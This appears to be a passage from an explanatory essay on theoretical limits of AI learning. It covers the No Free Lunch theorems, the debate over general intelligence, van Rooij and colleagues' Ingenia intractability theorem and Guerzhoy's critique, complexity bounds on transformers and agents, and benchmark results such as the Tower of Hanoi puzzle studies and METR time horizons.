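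A rule can have small parts that a learner cannot find. Modern encryption is fast to compute and so has a compositional form, but it is designed so that nobody can work out the key from examples of coded messages. The theorem of Danhofer and colleagues therefore shows only that a compact description exists. The evidence that learning can find it comes from the tasks on which learning has succeeded. Likewise, a claim that human behaviour in particular is too hard to learn needs its own proof.

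The human brain also relies on locality. In an interview excerpt (AI Podcast Clips, *Yann LeCun*), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks who was then at Meta, imagined cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. He was certain that the child would never see as well as other people, because cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. Nobody has done the experiment. A network that connects every pixel to every unit makes no assumption about which pixels are neighbours, so it learns equally well from ordinary images and from images shuffled in one fixed order. But it needs many more examples of ordinary images than a network that assumes locality.

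### What Wolpert thinks the theorems imply

In a 2020 review, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert describes the uniform average over problems as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms and warns against reading it as a description of the world. He has never claimed that all problems are equally likely. He considers the important result to be a formula that holds for any distribution of problems, in which an algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all functions, of each function's probability times the algorithm's performance on it. An algorithm does well when it is good at the probable functions, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with the distribution.

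Among the eight functions, the first search succeeds where the second fails only on 0, 1, 0, and the reverse is true only on 0, 0, 1. So the first search's advantage in probability of success equals the probability of 0, 1, 0 minus the probability of 0, 0, 1. Wolpert says the many person-years of research on the travelling salesman problem have presumably produced algorithms aligned with the instances researchers care about.

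Wolpert does insist that people should state their assumptions, and his main example is cross-validation. A scientist using cross-validation tests several learning methods on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who picks the one that does worst. Over all possible worlds, the second scientist's choice predicts unseen cases better as often as the first's does. Nobody would follow the second scientist, so everyone must be assuming something about how the real world relates to the methods they compare. He notes that researchers argue constantly about other assumptions, but that "nobody debates" this one and nobody has managed to write it down precisely.

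Goldblum and colleagues see less of a mystery. They calculated that if a program chose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's error on new examples would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. Wolpert objects to drawing general conclusions from such guarantees. The guarantees cover new examples from the same source, which may repeat old ones, and they extend to cases outside the data only if one assumes something about the world.

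He similarly argues that Lattimore and Hutter have not refuted the theorem, because they assume that simple problems are more probable and then derive the consequences. Lattimore and Hutter admit that this is a bias, but call it a universal one, since it favours no type of structured problem over another. Hutter and Samuel Rathmanner are blunter in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which calls the equal-weight assumption "absurd when applied to any real world situations". Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether an assumption that everyone makes deserves suspicion.

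For the debate about AI, the most important part of Wolpert's review is his treatment of scientists. A scientist turns data into a theory that predicts new data. That makes the scientist a learning algorithm in the sense of the theorems, so they apply to people exactly as they do to machines. If one scientist does better than another in some universes, the other does better in the rest.

### The case against general intelligence

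François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. He reasoned that if no method beats chance on all problems, intelligence exists only relative to particular problems, and general intelligence does not exist. In his view, a brain is fitted to a body and an environment, and its intelligence cannot be increased in isolation.

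Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied within weeks that the theorem averages over worlds that are almost all random, while the real world is highly ordered. Unlike chimpanzees, people also do many things evolution never prepared them for, such as travelling to the Moon.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. In an ordered world, one method can beat another on every problem that ever arises and do worse only on problems that never arise. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how far a machine could improve at the problems of this world. Chollet is still right that intelligence must fit its environment, but this implies only that a machine, like a person, needs assumptions that suit the world. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, and described human intelligence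 as general only in a limited sense. The theorem does not rule out this limited generality.

LeCun reopened the dispute in December 2025 when he said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

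LeCun replied that the brain can represent only a vanishingly small share of possible visual tasks. If the optic nerve has a million fibres, each on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A task that asks whether some pattern is present is a function that assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. The brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons. If 32 bits describe each one, 3.2 × 10^15 bits describe the whole brain, so it can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions.

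The count is correct, but the same limit applies to every physical system. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that all the matter in the observable universe could store about 10^90 bits. A computer that used all of it could represent at most 2^(10^90) functions, which is still a negligible share, because 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030. If "general" means able to represent every function, nothing can be general, and the word no longer distinguishes people from machines or good methods from bad ones.

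Nearly all the functions that the brain leaves out are also noise. The shortest description of each is a table of about 2^1,000,000 bits, so nobody could ever state such a task, let alone need it done. LeCun acknowledges that most such functions would look random to us. In the earlier interview he compared them to the positions of individual molecules in a gas, which people ignore and call heat. He added that those motions might have strong structure that human brains are not wired to perceive.

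The tasks worth arguing about have structure, but people can't do them. One is seeing through a scrambled optic nerve. Nearby points in a scene usually look alike, so a program could work out the original order of the fibres from which signals tend to agree, and then see normally. Chess is another example. LeCun said "we suck" at it, because people cannot hold a large tree of moves in memory. These examples suggest that people are not at the limit of what is possible and that machines could do better.

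Hassabis's argument also has a weakness. A program that tries every possible rule in order of length can learn anything computable too, given enough time, but the combinatorial explosion makes this kind of blind search impractical. Generality in the Turing-machine sense is easy to achieve and guarantees very little, so it can't explain why brains and large models learn so much in the time they have. They do so because their built-in assumptions fit the world well, which is close to what LeCun means by specialisation.

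The two men disagree about machines less than their words suggest. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He called forecasts of general AI within a year or two "complete delusion", but he based this on doubts about language models and on the complexity of the physical world. The count of functions does not support those doubts.

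LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They cite the no-free-lunch theorem to reject definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task. They restate the theorem in terms of resources, arguing that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. They conclude that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do neither as well as a specialist.

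The theorem does not involve energy or any other resource, so the restatement is a different argument. The restatement also assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

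AlphaFold supports Goldfeder and colleagues, since its designers built it for proteins alone. But general-purpose language models now read old handwriting, translate, and prove theorems that specialists could not. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trend across machine learning, with a few general designs replacing many specialised ones, and conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it directed each task to a specialised part of itself, as some large models already do. Having allowed this, they are arguing about how to build a general system, not whether one can exist.

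Their proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This goal is at least as ambitious as the definitions of general AI it is meant to replace.

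## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

The no-free-lunch theorem ignores computing time, so it can't show that a machine would take too long to learn what people can do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that it would. They consider an engineer who trains a program on examples of human behaviour, and argue that the task is intractable however good the training method is.

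Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Unlike Dreyfus, they and their four co-authors accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program would behave as people do, but they deny that anyone can find such a program by learning. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be like a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. They call such systems "decoys" and worry that psychologists will mistake them for models of the mind.

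### The learning problem

The argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can draw as many examples of human behaviour as necessary, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and n is the length of the situation. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has room for a program of at most K bits, and must find a program A within that limit such that

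Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where the probability is over situations drawn from D.

Random guessing succeeds at a rate of |B_s|/|B|, and the program must beat that rate by a margin ε(n). The margin must be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as it produces such a program with some non-negligible probability δ(n). Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, n is 1,000 and d is 2. Guessing succeeds 5% of the time, so a program passes if it succeeds 5.0001% of the time, and the method needs to produce such a program only once in a million attempts.

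Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Because they give Ingenia such favourable conditions and set such a low bar for success, they regard the problem's difficulty as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI in the real world.

### The proof

The proof relies on a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist in Tokyo, published in 2022 in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. It answered a question that researchers in learning theory had left open since the early 1990s. Van Rooij and colleagues use it in the form of a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and receives a number k and a promise that one of two statements is true:

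- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right noticeably more than half the time.

The solver must decide which statement is true. Hirahara's theorem implies that this is NP-hard, even though the two situations are very different.

Now suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

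1. Treat the n-bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the problem, which yields a program.
3. Test this program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats 50%, and "chance" if it does not.

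If a perfect program of at most k bits exists, each run of the learning method produces a program that beats guessing with probability at least δ. If δ is 1/100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of at most k bits beats guessing, the method can't produce one, and every score will be close to 50%. With a million fresh samples per test, chance typically moves a score by about 0.05 percentage points, so a program that is right 51% of the time is easy to tell from guessing.

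A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and so for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists. They write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Nobody has proved the assumption, which implies that P and NP differ. Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is that no fast method solves AI-by-Learning if the assumption holds.

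### The limit on program length

Hirahara's theorem depends heavily on the limit k. In his hard cases, the perfect program checks whether certain positions in the string contain an odd number of 1s. Gaussian elimination finds such parity rules quickly, and it also solves the parity constraints on which clause-learning solvers get stuck.

For example, suppose that 110 and 011 have the label 1 and 111 has the label 0. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the last bit but have different labels, so the last position must count. Since 011 has the label 1, the middle position cannot count, and since 110 has the label 1, the first position must. The label is therefore 1 if the first and last bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

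A parity rule takes only about n bits to write down, one for each position. Hirahara remarks that finding a rule that fits the samples is easy in these cases. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether a much shorter program could do the same job. If Ingenia's limit K is a little larger than n, Gaussian elimination learns these cases in polynomial time. Developers don't need the shortest possible program. For situations a million bits long, the parity rule would fit into 125 kilobytes, while developers' largest models occupy hundreds of gigabytes.

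If secure cryptography exists, learning is still hard in general without the limit on program length. But nobody has shown that it is NP-hard, and Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found that a large family of standard proof methods can't establish this unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The Ingenia theorem therefore applies to engineers who must keep their programs nearly as short as possible, which real engineers don't have to do.

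### One distribution or all of them

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raised a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy points out that the letter D changes meaning during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, provided that a polynomial-time program can sample from it.

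The proof requires a learning method that works on every distribution of this kind. A method that worked only on human behaviour would not help in step 2, where it would receive strings and labels unrelated to people. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof works if AI-by-Learning means learning from arbitrary distributions. But then the problem is misnamed, because it is the general problem of learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples.

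The theorem and the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw from it are therefore different statements:

- **The theorem:** for every fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- **The conclusion:** every fast learning method fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-hard, when the formula might have only two alternatives per clause, which would make it easy.

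He also shows that the same argument would imply that learning to label the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels that name the objects in them. The proof uses no facts about people, so every step still holds if we replace human behaviour with these labels.

A defender could reply that intractability is about how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Van Rooij and colleagues do allow that their problem may be solvable in practice for "trivially simple situations", and perhaps photographs are simple in this sense. But another of Guerzhoy's examples avoids this reply. In it, a program must learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for images of any size, yet the same argument would imply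 that it is intractable.

The objection also undermines the lower-bound claim. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data and setting a low standard for success, but harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. They have not shown that learning from an arbitrary distribution is no harder than learning from people.

The proof's standard for human-like behaviour is so low that a program can meet it without learning anything. Suppose behaviours are ten-character replies, with eight bits per character. There are 2^80 such strings, about 10^24, and nearly all are gibberish. If a million of them would be suitable in a given situation, a random string is suitable about once in 10^18 attempts. A program that always answers "not sure" does far better than that, even if the answer is suitable in only one situation in a hundred, so it passes the formal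 test. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless write that existing AI systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". They could raise the standard, but the difficulty of meeting it would then depend on what human behaviour is like, and the proof contains no information about that.

### Can the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to a repair. One is that nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour. To prove that learning it is NP-hard, one would have to translate known hard problems into examples of what people do, which requires an exact description of that behaviour. Arguing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary would not avoid this problem, because it is highly structured. For example, people who play chess follow the rules, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. The condition that a polynomial-time program can generate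 the samples doesn't capture this structure, since such a program could also produce random characters.

A defender of the proof could also try to repair it by identifying a subset of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms, such as encryption, produce outputs that nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps on the paper, and it is trivially impossible if they leave out something essential, such as a secret key. He adds that somebody has probably already written code for most of the complex algorithms people carry out, and the examples could include that code. Such cases are also rare, so a program could fail on all of them and still do far better than chance over all situations. The defender would have to explain why failure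 on that subset matters.

The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method fast on problems that suit them. Such assumptions helped image-recognition networks learn ImageNet. Researchers may never find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved that none exists.

The premise that thinking is computation guarantees that a successful fast learning method exists. If some program behaves as people do, then so does the output of a trivial "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that program. This method runs fast and succeeds on the distribution of human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write it, but its existence means that the conclusion "every fast learning method fails" is false if read literally. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that engineers can't find a good enough method in a realistic time. NP-hardness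 does not measure how hard it is to discover a method for one particular distribution.

Children are a more realistic example. If the brain is a computer, a child is a system that learns human behaviour from a limited sample of it in less than twenty years. One can object that the child starts with biases that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. This is a serious reason to expect the engineering to be difficult, but it does not prove that the learning problem is intractable.

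Guerzhoy makes a related point about evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Suppose that humans are purely physical and that, if P and NP differ, no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language. Then either P equals NP or the appearance of such creatures on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P and NP differ than believe in the accident. A simpler explanation, consistent with his earlier objection, is that producing such creatures was not one of the hard cases.

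### How van Rooij and colleagues defend the conclusion

Van Rooij has stressed in a post on X that the theorem relies only on distributions that a polynomial-time program can sample, not on arbitrary ones. This is a real strength, because if thinking is an efficient computation, human behaviour belongs to this class, and nobody can dismiss the hard cases as products of a process more powerful than a brain. But the class includes both distributions that are easy to learn, such as the brightness of images, and ones that are hard to learn, such as the output of encryption programs. We therefore can't tell from membership alone whether human behaviour is easy or hard to learn.

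Several AI companies have suggested that current methods are bound to lead to human-level AI. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that this claim requires a proof that a tractable procedure exists and that somebody has it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. However, a forecast can be well founded without a proof. Nobody proved in 1990 that a chess program would beat the world champion, but it was a sensible prediction because the programs were improving steadily.

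They also cite studies from 2023 in which speech-recognition networks and language models seemed human-like until researchers tested them more rigorously. They predict that this will keep happening, and that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Results like these can show where particular systems fall short. But if passing a test counts only as evidence that the test was too easy, no result could count against the theory.

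AI-by-Learning measures how closely a program's behaviour resembles that of people, not how well the program performs. Stockfish chooses moves that human players would not, yet it beats all of them. A valid proof that no program can learn to imitate people would therefore leave open whether programs can outperform them, particularly programs that learn from their own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did. Van Rooij and colleagues obscure this difference by using the phrase "human-like or human-level" throughout.

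In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem's claim that reaching human-level AI through machine learning would consume astronomical resources, and again conclude that systems built in the short term are decoys. They add that existing computational models of human abilities such as reasoning and planning are either tractable but limited to narrow inputs, or general but intractable. This supports the view that nobody yet understands how people reason so broadly and so fast, but not the claim that a trained program could not do it, because a program can succeed without a theory that explains it.

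The main text of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, although Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that published the original theorem, published his critique in 2026. Most of the article's other arguments don't depend on the theorem. In a statement from Radboud University, the researchers compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they could explain them. A program that predicts what people do may likewise do little to explain why they do it. That is a good warning for psychologists, and it would apply even if a program could predict human behaviour perfectly.

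### What the theorem does establish

Some efficiently generated data follows a short rule perfectly. If NP ⊄ BPP, no fast method can always find a rule no longer than that one that predicts the data even slightly better than guessing. This would refute the belief that a universal learner could quickly find every pattern in any data. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known in outline since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently.

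The theorem also leaves open whether learning is hard in typical cases. Hirahara's result concerns the worst case, and nobody has proved that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard on average. Even if they are hard on average, learning might still be easy in typical cases. Complexity theorists have not ruled out a world, usually called Pessiland, in which NP problems are hard on average but every function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse on typical inputs, which would make cryptography impossible. Hirahara and his colleague Mikito Nanashima have also called it "Learnabilica", because efficient algorithms would exist there for many learning tasks on typical inputs.

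In Pessiland, NP problems are hard on average, but the secure one-way functions that cryptography depends on do not exist. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) reduces the question of whether such a world exists to a narrow gap between two results about estimating the length of the shortest program that fits nearly all the data. NP problems are hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate this length to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ, a number that measures how much outside help a program needs to generate the examples. Secure one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length to within a certain constant times ℓ. Because the two factors are so close, Hirahara and Nanashima think Pessiland probably does not exist. If they are right and NP problems are hard on average, then some learning problems are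 also hard in typical cases. Learning from encrypted messages would be an example, but showing that human behaviour is hard to learn would still need a separate argument.

The critics of the 1970s made a different leap. They knew how many steps unguided search takes on tasks such as chess and theorem proving, and concluded that other methods would fail on those tasks too. The Ingenia theorem covers every method, including future ones, but only for the collection of all efficiently generated distributions, and van Rooij and colleagues apply it to a single distribution. Both arguments leave out the structure of the task. Chess had regularities that a program could learn, and so does human behaviour, since people have similar bodies, live in the same physical world and, within each community, share a language. To prove their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that these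 regularities are too weak or too well hidden for any method that engineers could devise. The success of language models, which learn mostly from what people have written, suggests the opposite.

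## Do complexity bounds on language models limit what AI agents can do?

The Ingenia theorem is about training. Another argument is about the computation a trained model does to produce an answer. Language models write one token (a fragment of text) at a time, and a model's design limits how much arithmetic goes into each. Sikka and Sikka (2025) conclude in *Hallucination Stations* that some tasks are therefore beyond any language model and any agent built on one. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as booking travel or editing code, with little or no supervision.

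### The bound and its examples

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer compares every token with the tokens before it. If the text has N tokens and the model represents each by a list of d numbers, the comparisons take about N² × d operations. This count depends on the text's length, not its meaning. Sikka and Sikka found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they tested, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

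*Hallucination Stations*, by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, argues that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more steps than it performs. Their theorem says that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate". Their proof cites the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, in which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. They add that agents can't reliably check each other's work because, for example, an agent would have to compare about 10^17 routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Vishal Sikka was blunter about agents in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*: "There is no way they can be reliable".

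The bound is correct for a single token. If a question takes 10^15 operations to settle and a model answers it in one token after 10^11 operations, the model has either recalled the answer or guessed. But most answers have many tokens, and Sikka and Sikka describe each token as the result of its own N² × d calculation, so the total computation grows with the length of the answer. Similarly, a processor does a limited amount of work in each clock cycle, and longer computations take more cycles.

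The examples are weak even as illustrations of the single-token bound. Multiplying two 100-by-100 grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. A prompt that contains both grids has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is 400 million, well above the million needed. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't strengthen the examples, because it shows only that some problems need n³ steps. The schoolbook method for multiplying grids takes about n³ steps, but Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81.

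Another example is the task of listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n. With two tokens and k = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, a long list for anyone to write out. Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't work out the number of strings either, but that number is just 2^20.

The 20-city claim holds only under its stipulation that the agent compares the routes one by one. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

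Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" in an unusual way, counting a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the computation. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that the answers will be wrong, which is what matters to someone relying on an agent.

### What writing out the steps adds

The number of sequential steps limits what a model can do in one pass more than the amount of arithmetic does. Complexity theorists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so a wide, shallow circuit can do many operations at once but few in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is.

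*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. This is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits with a polynomial number of gates, each of which tests whether enough of its inputs are on.

Imagine that someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. Following the ball is easy by taking the swaps in order. But if two complexity classes are different, as theorists believe, no constant-depth circuit of this kind can do it for every n. (Five is the smallest number of cups for which this is true.) A transformer that must name the cup right after reading the swaps would therefore fail once the list is long enough.

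If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap, which the model can handle in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a transformer allowed to write t tokens before answering can do whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's result in about t² + n² steps for an input of length n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

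| Tokens written before the answer | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Perhaps slightly more, but still not whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Proportional to n | At least every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cup game |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write unlimited tokens, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. Each token records one step of the computation, and the model looks back through the tokens to find what the machine last stored at a given place in memory.

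These theorems concern idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They show that suitable settings exist, but don't show that training will find them or that a real model will make no errors. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, escape the bound. Their first reason is that each step is still subject to it, but this doesn't matter if the task divides into easy steps, as every problem in P does. Their second is that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks, which is true of a model working alone. An ordinary computer performs 10^12 simple steps in under 20 minutes, while a model writing one token per step at 1,000 tokens a second would need 32 years.

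### Long multiplication in one pass, in steps and by calculator

To multiply 4,736 by 8,259 on paper, one multiplies 4,736 by 9, 50, 200 and 8,000, which gives 42,624, 236,800, 947,200 and 37,888,000, and then adds these to get 39,114,624. The middle digits are the hardest to produce directly because each depends on several products and on carries from the columns to its right.

Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products plus the additions. Even the small Llama model does billions of operations per token, so it has enough computation to answer in one pass. The TC0 limit doesn't rule this out either, since TC0 circuits can multiply. But training would have to produce a network that handles all the columns in parallel, and it often doesn't. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

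Writing out the 20-digit multiplication in full takes about 1,000 digits of working, and each digit needs only a small product or sum and a carry. The difficulty is then accuracy, because a model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time completes all 1,000 without a mistake only 37% of the time.

With a calculator doing the 400 products, the model only has to copy 40 digits into the request and 40 digits of the result into its answer. At the same accuracy per digit, it succeeds 92% of the time.

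Running code extends this to any computation. An agent can write the Held–Karp program in a few hundred tokens, and the computer then carries out the 400 million steps. The bound limits the arithmetic behind each token, but a system that works in a loop, stores results in files and runs programs can do as much computing as its machines and time allow. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than one, and that composite systems may reduce the problem, but they state their theorem for agents without these exceptions. An agent with a computer still faces every limit that applies to computers, so NP-hard problems remain as hard for it as for any other program.

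### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Models can also fail well before any complexity bound applies. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models without tools on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a line swap sides. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. In the fourth puzzle, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move.

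| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and Sikka and Sikka cited the result to support their own argument.

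*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. River crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and the models scored zero on those instances. In Tower of Hanoi, listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, more than the 64,000 available. Some models deliberately stopped early, and their output gave the answer's length as the reason. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

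Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the unsolvable instances and the largest towers, and accuracy still collapsed. Writing out the moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the output limit, yet models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they could have reached the limit. So output limits and impossible puzzles explain the failures on the largest instances but not why the collapse began at smaller sizes.

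The failures don't look like the result of a complexity bound either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few river crossing puzzles of that size in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. The researchers barred tools to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. That is a reasonable way to study a model, but the results don't show how an agent with tools would perform.

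Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got language models to solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. At an error rate of 1% per move, a model would on average go wrong after about 100. Their system gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which saw only the information it needed for that move. It asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and it discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

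1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the system solves the whole tower about 99% of the time. It needs just over four votes per move on average. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were enough.

Voting doesn't help if the models tend to make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the task into steps themselves and left open how a system could find a good division on its own. Real projects rarely come divided into a million small steps, each with one correct answer.

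### How long are the tasks that agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve to the results to show how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

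*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a METR time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed how fast they were doubling.

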